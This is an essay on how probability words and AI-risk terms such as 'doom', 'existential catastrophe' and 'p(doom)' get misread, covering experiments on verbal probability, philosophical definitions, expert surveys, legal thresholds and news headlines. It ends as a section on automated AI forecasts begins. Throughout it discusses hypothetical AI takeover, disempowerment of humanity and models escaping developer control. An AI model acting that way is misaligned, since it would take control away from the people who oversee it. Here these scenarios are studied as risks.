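A speaker who says what AI "could" do may be describing the worst case. In *Verbal Probabilities: An Alternative Approach*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova told people about a sample of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked which durations were "certain" and which were "possible". People associated "certain" with short durations and "possible" with long or maximum ones, even though few batteries lasted that long. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon describe the same pattern for other quantities whose middle values are the most common.

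People can reasonably use "possible" or "can" for an upper limit. Someone who says that a car can reach 200 kilometres an hour doesn't mean that it usually does. But people may also think the limit is fairly probable. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) found that predictions of what can happen are extreme, but that people believe them to be probable. Advertising and drug warnings raise a similar problem. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkuková and Teigen) found, in experiments on products such as cosmetics and medicines, that people thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than intended benefits.

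"Could" probably works much the same way. Suppose a safety team lists the damage an AI system might do if it escaped human control, from a few hours of disruption to the death of everyone. When asked what the system could do, the team names the worst outcome, which it considers 0.1% likely. A journalist accurately reports that the system "could kill everyone", and readers assume the team thinks this fairly likely. The team could prevent the mistake by giving the 0.1% figure or by saying which outcome it considers most likely.

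### The number of alternatives

An outcome can also feel more or less certain depending on how the speaker divides the alternatives. Windschitl and Wells asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 24% chance of winning. In one version, five other people held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, one person held 52 tickets and the other four held 15 between them.

Ninety-six people rated their chance of winning a raffle in words, which the researchers scored from 0 for "impossible" to 10 for "certain". The average was 6.1 when the other tickets were evenly spread and 5.3 when one rival held most of them. Another 96 people answered in percentages, and their averages were 33% and 31%, too close to show a real difference. People apparently understood that their chance was about the same in both cases, but felt more confident when nobody else had more tickets than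 they did.

Windschitl and Wells think that a quick, intuitive process compares an outcome with its most likely alternative. The correct calculation compares it with all the alternatives combined, which people are more likely to do when asked for a percentage. The effect also appeared in how concerned people felt and what they chose to do. A later paper, *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (2001), replicated it in three more experiments.

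Suppose an AI researcher gives extinction a 20% probability. In one talk, the researcher contrasts this with an 80% chance that humanity survives, and in another, divides survival into five futures with a 16% chance each. Extinction is now the most probable outcome listed, so the second audience may feel more certain that it will happen. The researcher may feel this too, and choose a stronger word for the same 20%.

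### Opposite effects on extinction

Human extinction is about as severe as an event can be, which should make people read a probability word as a higher number, but it has never happened, which should make them read the word as a lower one. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

The averaging formula shows why the answer is hard to guess. Suppose the base rate of extinction is zero and a reader normally takes "likely" to mean 70%. If that usual meaning has a weight of 0.8, the reader will take "extinction is likely" to mean 56%. If severity then adds eight points, the difference between deafness and insomnia in the French experiment, the result is 64%, so the speaker seems less worried than "likely" would normally suggest. With a weight of 0.9, the result would be 71%, and the two effects would almost cancel out.

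Readers may use a base rate other than zero for human extinction. Most species that ever lived have died out, so a reader who thinks of them will start from a high figure, while one who thinks of all the failed predictions that the world was about to end will start from a very low one.

The balance between base rates and severity may also depend on the word. Base rates have much less influence on how people read words for low probabilities, so severity could matter more when a speaker calls extinction "unlikely". Readers might then give "unlikely" a higher number than usual and "likely" a lower one. If so, they would underestimate how much a worried expert and an unworried one disagree.

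### "Doomed"

"We are doomed" expresses both an outcome and a probability. Taken literally, it means that disaster is certain and nobody can prevent it. But people also say that a picnic is doomed when they see a dark cloud, so when someone uses the word about AI, a listener has to decide whether the speaker thinks disaster is certain, thinks it is highly probable, or is joking.

Suppose Nadia, an AI expert, puts the chance of disaster at 80% if companies continue to develop AI as they do now, and at 10% if governments agree on strict limits. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will agree, so her overall probability of disaster is half of 80% plus half of 10%, which is 45%. In an interview she says, "If we carry on like this, we're doomed". The headline, "We're doomed, says AI expert", leaves out her condition.

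A reader who takes the headline literally will think Nadia puts the probability at 100%, more than twice her actual figure. The reader will also misunderstand what she thinks people should do. She believes strict limits would reduce the probability of disaster by 70 percentage points, but if humanity were doomed, limits would achieve nothing.

"We are not doomed" can mislead people in the other direction. It means only that disaster isn't inevitable, so Nadia could honestly say it, and so could someone who put the chance of disaster at 90%. But because the phrase is negative, it probably makes listeners think of reasons things will turn out well. Many would be surprised to learn that the speaker's estimate was 45%, let alone 90%.

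### "Non-zero chance"

A "non-zero chance" is literally any probability above 0%. Apart from logical impossibilities, such as a square circle, almost anything has a non-zero chance of happening. The phrase applies to a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million, and also to an event with a 90% chance.

Listeners usually take "non-zero" to mean more than "above zero" because they expect a speaker to tell them something useful. If a scientist bothers to say that AI has a non-zero chance of killing everyone, listeners may reasonably assume that the scientist doesn't mean one in a billion. Although "non-zero" contains a negation, "a non-zero chance" probably works as a positive phrase, since it draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. Some listeners may also suspect that the scientist is understating the risk.

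The phrase "non-zero chance" makes more sense as a reply. If one speaker says there is no risk at all, another can answer that the chance is non-zero, meaning only that the first speaker claimed too much. Someone who quotes only the answer makes a modest correction look like a warning.

Patt and Schrag review evidence that people react much more strongly to a change from 0% to 1% than to a change from 36% to 37%. They also note that people tend to treat a very small probability either as impossible or as something they must act on. Calling a risk "non-zero" rules out treating it as impossible but doesn't indicate its size. A listener who had never considered extinction from AI could therefore become very worried without learning whether the speaker thinks the probability is one in a billion or one in ten.

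The size of the probability matters even when the outcome is extinction. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone dying means eight expected deaths, while a 1% chance means 80 million. Both chances are non-zero, but only the 1% chance would justify a large effort to prevent extinction.

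## What extinction, existential catastrophe and doom refer to

A 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of existential catastrophe are different claims, and a 5% chance of doom could mean either or something else. People use these terms interchangeably because the most familiar scenario, in which AI kills everyone, seems to fit all of them. The differences matter most when humanity survives but permanently loses something.

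Suppose AI systems take control of everything beyond Earth but leave the planet to humans, who live there in peace and comfort for as long as it stays habitable. The humans govern themselves but can never settle anywhere else. This "Earth-only future" is one of the worst possible outcomes under some definitions and not a disaster at all under others.

### Extinction

Extinction means the death of every human being, and it is the narrowest of the three terms. It doesn't cover a future in which humanity survives but never settles beyond Earth, or a war that kills 99% of humanity.

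Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction people fear must be premature extinction. Homo sapiens could also disappear by slowly evolving into another species, which wouldn't necessarily be a loss. Greaves concludes that the best definition of existential catastrophe based on extinction is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

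That works well for evolution but badly for AI. If sentient AI systems killed every human and then flourished for a billion years, intelligent and sentient life from Earth would still exist, but few people would say that humanity had avoided extinction. The plain meaning is therefore safer in public debate.

### Existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the wider category of existential risk, which he defined as a danger that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

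In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because Earth could stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would deprive humanity of that future. If extinction is so bad because the future is lost, then other ways of losing the future belong in the same category.

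The 2013 paper also redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early or to ruin, drastically and for good, its "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom divided such outcomes into four classes and used "technological maturity" to mean roughly the greatest control over nature that any civilisation could achieve.

| Class | What happens |
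|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it, for example because civilisation collapses for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it, but in a way that permanently wastes most of the value it could have created |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, then ruins them permanently |

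"Humanity" in this table means all intelligent life that comes from Earth, which can include AI. That makes the Earth-only future hard to classify. By Bostrom's figures, a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ years of human life, while the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴. If the AI systems make nothing of value beyond Earth, humanity in the wide sense has kept about one part in ten quadrillion of what it could have had, and the Earth-only future is a flawed realisation. Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation include a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing.

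But if the AI systems are conscious and live wonderful lives, little or nothing may have been wasted, and the Earth-only future isn't an existential catastrophe. Two people could agree on every fact about that future and still classify it differently because they disagree about what is valuable. Bostrom accepts this and calls existential risk "in part an evaluative notion".

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. Ord is deliberately vague about how much of that potential must be lost, but says that very little can remain. The three main types are extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia it never escapes.

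Under this definition, the answer depends on whether the AI systems are moral agents, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that humans create. If the AI systems qualify, humanity still has the universe; otherwise it has one planet, and the loss is probably drastic enough to count.

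Ord argues that merely freezing civilisation in its present state could be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents who decide not to educate a child. The child doesn't suffer straight away but loses most of what life could have offered. By that reasoning, the Earth-only future could also be an existential catastrophe, although most of the people living in it would be surprised to hear that. Its peace and comfort hardly fit Ord's description of dystopias as "locked into a terrible form".

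### Expected value

Defining existential catastrophe as a permanent loss also causes a problem. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems wrong to say that an existential catastrophe occurred. Yet anyone worried about existential catastrophe would want to prevent such a takeover.

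"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a global totalitarian takeover that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping is an existential catastrophe because it makes good futures much less likely, even if humanity does later escape.

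Under this definition, whether the Earth-only future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what people could have expected beforehand. Suppose that a flourishing civilisation across the universe would be worth 1,000 units, the Earth-only future 10 and extinction 0. If there was a 60% chance of flourishing and a 40% chance of extinction, the expected value was 600. An event that settles humanity into the Earth-only future cuts this to 10, a loss of 98%, so it is an existential catastrophe.

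Now suppose that the chance of flourishing was only 0.1% and extinction was otherwise certain. The expected value was then 1, and the same event raises it to 10. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe, from the Greek for "good". So an optimist about AI could correctly call an event an existential catastrophe, while a pessimist could correctly call the same event an existential eucatastrophe.

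Somebody also has to decide how large a "large fraction" is. Greaves writes one version of the definition as an inequality, which in simplified notation is

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

Here V is the value of the world, C is the event in question, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the chosen fraction. The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through extinction. Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable choices for α. In the earlier optimistic case, the expected value was 600. If the AI systems do some good with the universe, so that the Earth-only future is worth 240, the loss is 60%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

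Greaves also finds a flaw in this version. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and its subjects find out years later. The discovery satisfies the inequality because it sharply lowers their expectations, but it only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened. Greaves therefore leans towards counting only the changes in value that an event would cause, and not what people would learn from it.

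These refinements matter more to philosophers than to voters, but they show that "existential catastrophe" has no single technical meaning. Someone who says "I mean it in the technical sense" still hasn't said whether the term covers the Earth-only future.

### "Existential" in everyday English

Outside philosophy, an existential threat is something that could end the existence of whatever the speaker is talking about. Streaming can be an existential threat to a cinema chain, and AI to the translation profession, without anyone dying. The everyday sense is wider than the technical one because it can apply to anything, from a newspaper to a country, but narrower because the thing has to stop existing. The Earth-only future ends nobody's existence, so most newspaper readers wouldn't call it existential.

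A speaker can prevent some of this confusion by saying whose existence is at stake. The motion of the 2023 Munk Debate, that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", left this out. If a publisher calls AI an existential threat, meaning a threat to publishing, a reader who has been following the debate about extinction may think it means a threat to humanity. Conversely, a researcher who warns of an existential risk to humanity may sound like an executive worried about competition.

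A third sense of "existential" concerns the meaning of life. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a sense of purpose, in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing worthwhile left to do because AI does everything better. They call such people "existentially adrift". The same paper uses "existential risks" for extinction and permanent loss of potential.

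Bostrom originally described existential risks as global and "terminal", a word that can also mislead. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes that a reader would naturally take "terminal" to mean human extinction, but that Bostrom's sense includes disasters that people survive. His examples of a terminal outcome for an individual include a life sentence in prison.

Specialists don't always keep to the technical sense either. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could wipe out humanity, gives the wider definition of existential risk and then uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk. Convergence Analysis also found people confusing the risk with the catastrophe. In one example, researchers wrote that a certain kind of pandemic had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant the chance of causing extinction,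 since any such pandemic carries some risk of that.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when the speaker means extinction, because "existential risk" is jargon and everyone understands extinction. Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to calling a survivable outcome "existential", but keeps the term to stay consistent with earlier work. Keeping it is reasonable in a philosophy journal, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice is better for a newspaper or a parliament.

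### Whether disempowerment is doom

The biggest disagreement about what "doom" covers concerns disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future.

A participant in a web forum dispute argued that a 20% p(doom) is compatible with a 90% to 98% probability of existential catastrophe. In the participant's view, many people who give low figures expect AI to end up with nearly everything, but leave this out of their p(doom) because they imagine AI would let humanity keep the solar system or something like it. People who hear a low p(doom) can then mistake optimism about survival for optimism about humanity's future.

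Others replied that it was absurd to put the loss of galaxies nobody has ever visited in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. They argued that most people compare the future with what they have now, which doesn't include those galaxies. One participant had understood the two terms the other way round, taking "existential risk" to mean that everyone dies and "doom" to mean that humanity survives in a bad state.

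The first participant also noted that ambiguity can make a danger sound greater than it is. Someone may state a very high p(doom) that includes fairly mild forms of disempowerment, while giving extinction only a 50% chance. The suggested remedy was to stop using "doom" and give a separate probability for permanent disempowerment, which would work whichever side is right about the word's meaning.

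An informal online poll gives some idea of how people use the word "doom". The poll was aimed mainly at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It listed outcomes from worst to mildest and asked respondents for the mildest one they would still call doom. The list started with a catastrophe of suffering, followed by extinction and then stranger possibilities, such as an AI that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever. The outcomes near the mild end included futures in which AI takes over without bloodshed and human welfare rises quickly.

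Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not consider disempowerment to be doom. That sample is far too small to establish how effective altruists use the word, let alone the general public. Even a random sample of that size could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, and these respondents were self-selected.

By the pollster's own estimate, if somebody builds AI as capable as humans, there is a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The pollster's p(doom) is therefore 15% as most of the respondents define doom, and 75% if all disempowerment counts.

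The Earth-only future is a particularly mild case, since humans still govern themselves. Whether people would call it disempowerment depends on whether they are thinking of everything humans can never do or of daily life. Anyone who includes disempowerment in a p(doom) should therefore say roughly how bad it has to be to count.

### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is just as unclear. *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three meanings. A doomer may think that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable, or that it is inevitable and not worth resisting. The last meaning is common in arguments about climate change, but few people hold that view about AI.

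The word probably broadened because people set different thresholds for using it. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that a typical online argument about AI is between someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero and someone who thinks it is any other number. To the first person, even someone who says 10% can look like a doomer. Among people who already take the risk seriously, the word is more useful for picking out the most pessimistic. Alexander put the risk at about 33% and claimed to be less of a doomer than some, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose estimate seemed to be over 90%.

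Hostility also contributed to the misreading of "doomer". *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes it as a derogatory term coined by opponents of the worriers, and an insult works best when it makes moderate people sound extreme. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* accepts that many people use the word only as shorthand for someone who is worried and has a high p(doom), but advises against it because others mean it as an insult. The replacement it suggests, "AI pessimist", can also mislead, because some fierce critics of the AI industry are pessimistic about its effects on society but think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

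A person who gives doom a 10% probability thinks it probably won't happen, but calling them a "doomer" suggests that they expect it. The label also hides disagreements among the people it covers. Someone at 10% may want companies to build advanced AI carefully, while someone at 95% may want them to stop.

### Paul Christiano's several numbers

One person can give a range of p(doom) figures without changing any beliefs. In an April 2023 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who had previously led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also said the chance of doom might rise to about 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level.

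Headlines about Christiano's estimates used different figures. Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, used the lower range. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of that range, and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* led with 50%. All three articles quoted both of Christiano's statements, so anyone who read past the headline could have seen that the two figures were for different outcomes.

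Christiano also published a fuller set of estimates, partly because people were misinterpreting the numbers from the podcast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them:

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from AI takeover, 9% from other causes |
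| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from AI takeover, 9% from mass death without a takeover, 15% from other failures |

A reporter could present 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom), and each would be correct for some meaning of "doom". The figure for deaths from AI takeover alone is 11%. The 46% includes futures in which AI never takes over, but people use it to create a permanent dystopia or, in his words, end up "driving ourselves crazy".

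None of these is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, so a disaster that left three billion survivors would count. Although he was trying hard to separate the meanings, he wasn't quite consistent. He described the 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than takeover, and later as an "additional extinction probability". He acknowledged that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two were close.

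The choice of number also affects who appears to agree with whom. Alexander's essay, which came out shortly before the podcast, listed Christiano at 10% to 20%. That was below the average of about 30% for people working on AI alignment and well below the 50% given by Holden Karnofsky, who was answering a slightly different question. At 46%, Christiano would have been above the alignment workers' average and close to Karnofsky. The others' listed figures might also have been different if they had given a separate one for each outcome.

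These are one person's guesses from 2023, and Christiano may think differently now. Christiano warned readers at the time to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said the same belief might come out as 33% one day and 66% another. The gap between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless. But the gap between 11% and 46% comes mostly from counting different outcomes, so more careful estimation would not close it.

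### "Catastrophic" and "systemic" risk in law

"Catastrophe" usually covers disasters much smaller than extinction. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, and use the word only for disasters from which humanity can recover. Lawmakers have set far lower thresholds.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human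 oversight.

Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50 in the law. A low threshold makes sense for a regulator, who wants companies to prevent disasters far smaller than extinction. But if a company tells California that one of its models carries a 1% catastrophic risk, a reader who uses Grey and Segerie's definition will imagine a 1% chance of harm to 800 million people, when the company may be thinking of a cyberattack that injures nobody and costs two billion dollars.

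The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths. It means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on things like public health, security and fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice for such models, which companies can choose to sign, requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

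"Systemic" also has two meanings. Grey and Segerie use it only for harms that nobody planned, which excludes a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. The EU treats that case as a standard example of systemic risk.

The two sets of rules would also treat the start of the Earth-only future differently. The EU code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so the term could apply even if nobody got hurt. Under the Californian definition, a bloodless takeover would be catastrophic only if a single incident caused more than a billion dollars in property losses.

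## Unstated deadlines and assumptions

Two people who both use "doom" to mean only extinction, and who hold the same beliefs about the future, can still give very different figures for it. One may be thinking of this decade and the other of all time, or only one may be giving an estimate that assumes somebody will build superintelligence.

### This decade, this century or ever

Omar and Greta both think that, in any year humanity reaches, AI has a 1% chance of wiping it out. A journalist asks each of them for a p(doom). Omar thinks of the next ten years and says 10%. Greta thinks of the period from 2027 to 2100 and says 52%.

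People who give different figures for the risk of extinction can each be right for the period they had in mind. If the risk is 1% each year, the chance of surviving n years in a row is 0.99ⁿ, and the risk over the whole period is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Time window | Years | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The next year | 1 | 1% |
| The next ten years | 10 | 9.6% |
| 2027 to 2100 | 74 | 52% |
| The next 300 years | 300 | 95% |
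| Ever | No limit | Approaches 100% |

Adding up a 1% annual risk gives nearly the right answer for a decade, but it overstates the risk over longer periods, giving 74% for the rest of the century and an impossible 300% for 300 years. This happens because humanity can die out only once, so the risk in 2090 counts only if people are still alive then.

Listeners have no convention for telling which row of the table a speaker has in mind. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within the 21st century. A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* had mostly seen people discuss the next ten years or less, and King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. The campaign group PauseAI, which collects published figures, warns in its *List of p(doom) values*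 that speakers often don't specify a time horizon, which makes the numbers hard to compare.

The same commenter pointed out that some people would give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. They think today's language models won't lead to human-level AI, but that such AI will be hard to control when it comes. They can look like optimists or pessimists, depending on the deadline in the question.

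### "The next decade" and "the end of the decade"

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger warned of a risk above 10% "within the next decade". CBS News soon left the deadline out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Others, including Shendruk, changed it to 2030.

The date may have come from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) quoted both researchers correctly, but its headline combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension.

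Misreading a 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 as a 10% risk by the end of 2030 more than doubles the claimed risk. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over the decade amounts to only about 4% by the end of 2030. Someone who expected a 10% risk by then would, on the same assumption, expect about 22% over the decade.

Even "by 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. That one-year difference hardly matters over a century, but counting from September 2026, the later deadline makes the time window almost a third longer.

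### When the yearly risk changes

A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model for asteroid strikes, since next year will be much like this one. It is a bad model for AI if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. The risk would then start close to zero, rise once those systems were built, and perhaps fall again if humanity survived the first few years.

Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* show how much a deadline can change a probability of extinction. Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone who accepts these estimates might also think that AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, and no chance of doing so later. That person would put the probability of extinction at 5% by 2027, 10% by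 2034 and 15% by 2045, and never above 20% for any deadline.

A listener who heard only "10% by 2034", and assumed the same risk every year from 2027, would calculate a risk of 22% by 2045 and 62% by 2100. The 62% is more than three times the highest probability the speaker could ever give.

Not everyone agrees that the danger would pass so quickly. Growiec and Prettner describe cases in which AI takes control but people die out only later, perhaps after the AI gains a new capability. The risk would then continue for as long as the AI stayed in power, and a constant yearly rate might be a fair approximation for that period.

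Uncertainty about the yearly rate also affects the long-term risk. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2% has the same 1% average as Omar and Greta, and a similar figure for ten years, about 9%. But by 2100 this person's figure is 39%, not 52%. Each year that humanity survives is some evidence that the true rate is zero, so the expected yearly risk falls over time.

### Assuming that superintelligence arrives

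A figure can also depend on an assumption that the speaker never mentions. If E is extinction caused by AI and S is the arrival of superintelligence, both within the century, then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | S) is the conditional probability of extinction if superintelligence arrives. If that probability is 30%, the chance that superintelligence arrives is 40%, and there is no risk if it doesn't, the overall probability of extinction is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 12%.

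Two people who agree on all of this could report 30% and 12%, because the first assumes that superintelligence arrives and the second factors in the 40% chance that it does. A listener who takes the 30% as an overall probability will think the first person is two and a half times as worried as the second. Someone else may mistake the 12% for a conditional probability, multiply it by 40% again, and get 4.8%, which is too low.

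"No risk otherwise" is a strong assumption, because weaker AI might still help someone design a deadly pathogen. If the risk without superintelligence were 1% rather than zero, the total would rise to 12.6%.

Another commenter on King's essay complained that p(doom) ignores what people do about the danger, and so makes disaster seem like a constant of nature. An overall probability does account for what people might do, because it averages over their possible actions, weighted by how likely each is. But the average doesn't show how much their choices matter. Nadia's 45% in the earlier example was an average of 80% without strict limits on AI and 10% with them, which nobody could have worked out from the 45% alone.

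### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about superintelligence. It doesn't specify how likely anyone is to build superintelligence, or when. Someone could accept the claim and still expect humanity to survive because they think governments will stop the builders in time. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 98% chance of extinction if they do, puts the overall chance of extinction from superintelligence at 49%.

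The claim becomes an unconditional prediction when somebody repeats it without the "if", for instance by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will kill everyone. People who already assume that companies will build superintelligence may not notice the change, but that assumption isn't part of the original claim.

Lists of estimates can also leave out conditions and deadlines. Shendruk identifies Yudkowsky by the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gives a p(doom) of over 95%, with no condition or deadline. A reader can't tell whether the figure assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. This matters because the title is a warning against building it, which would be useless if everyone were going to die anyway.

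The conditional form can also make agreement look more significant than it is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might accept the title without being worried, just as they might accept that anyone who built a time machine could change history.

### Isaac King's case against "p(doom)"

King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term altogether. The first reason is its ambiguity. By King's count, p(doom) can mean:

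- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
- the probability that we die shortly after AGI arrives, assuming that it does;
- the probability that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, assuming that it does;
- "like 10 other things", including Fridman's open-ended version and versions that count nuclear war or climate change.

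People who interpret a risk word differently can end up arguing about different questions. One may be asking whether language models can ever become AGI, while the other is asking whether superintelligence would be hard to align with human goals.

King's other reasons concern persuasion. Explicit probabilities seem odd to most people, especially when attached to an odd claim, and opponents can easily dismiss them as made up. The term has also come to mark its users as part of the group that worries about AI, which makes it easy to mock. King recommends describing a specific event to listeners who understand probability and using ordinary language, such as "It's risky", with everyone else.

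A commenter replied that "It's risky" invites the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. Listeners also interpret ordinary probability words in very different ways, a drawback of King's advice that *Stop talking about p(doom)* doesn't discuss. King labels the whole essay "complete speculation". The argument from ambiguity is easier to confirm than the one about persuasion, since people demonstrably use "p(doom)" in different ways, but stating the outcome, the deadline and the condition would resolve the ambiguity without giving up numbers.

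One reader suggested splitting the term into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Another doubted that this would make the estimate more reliable. Both have a point, since the split would show where two people disagree even if each part were still a guess.

### Experts who answer both 62% and 2%

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions specify the outcome, deadline and assumption, which avoids much of this confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

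The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For the same deadline, the median expert gave a 2% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

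The figures are compatible because the event put at 62% could be a cyberattack that kills nobody, while the one put at 2% is a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A headline that "experts expect an AI disaster by 2050" would be accurate for the 62%, but many readers would imagine something closer to the 2% event. Even that event need not mean extinction, since most people could survive it.

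Experts also gave a 50% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the overall probability by 2035 is roughly half of 62%, or 31%. This figure is approximate because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Still, reporting "a 50% chance by 2035" would greatly overstate the forecast.

For the larger catastrophe, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert forecasts:

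| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A reporter could truthfully write that experts put the risk at 0.08% or at 10%, a 125-fold difference, although both figures come from the same group of experts and describe the same outcome. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the forecast for 2030 is about twelve times as high. In their written explanations, forecasters said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

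The 2% for slow progress is also easy to misread as the risk in a century without very powerful AI. The assumption covers progress only until 2030, so superintelligence could still arrive in 2040.

### Forecasts by AI systems

The automated forecasts that Harford describes come from the same institute. Harford calls the project the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, though its official name is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. Four leading AI models, from different model families, research each question on the web and submit probabilities, and AIRO publishes the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results from 10 September 2026 for a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

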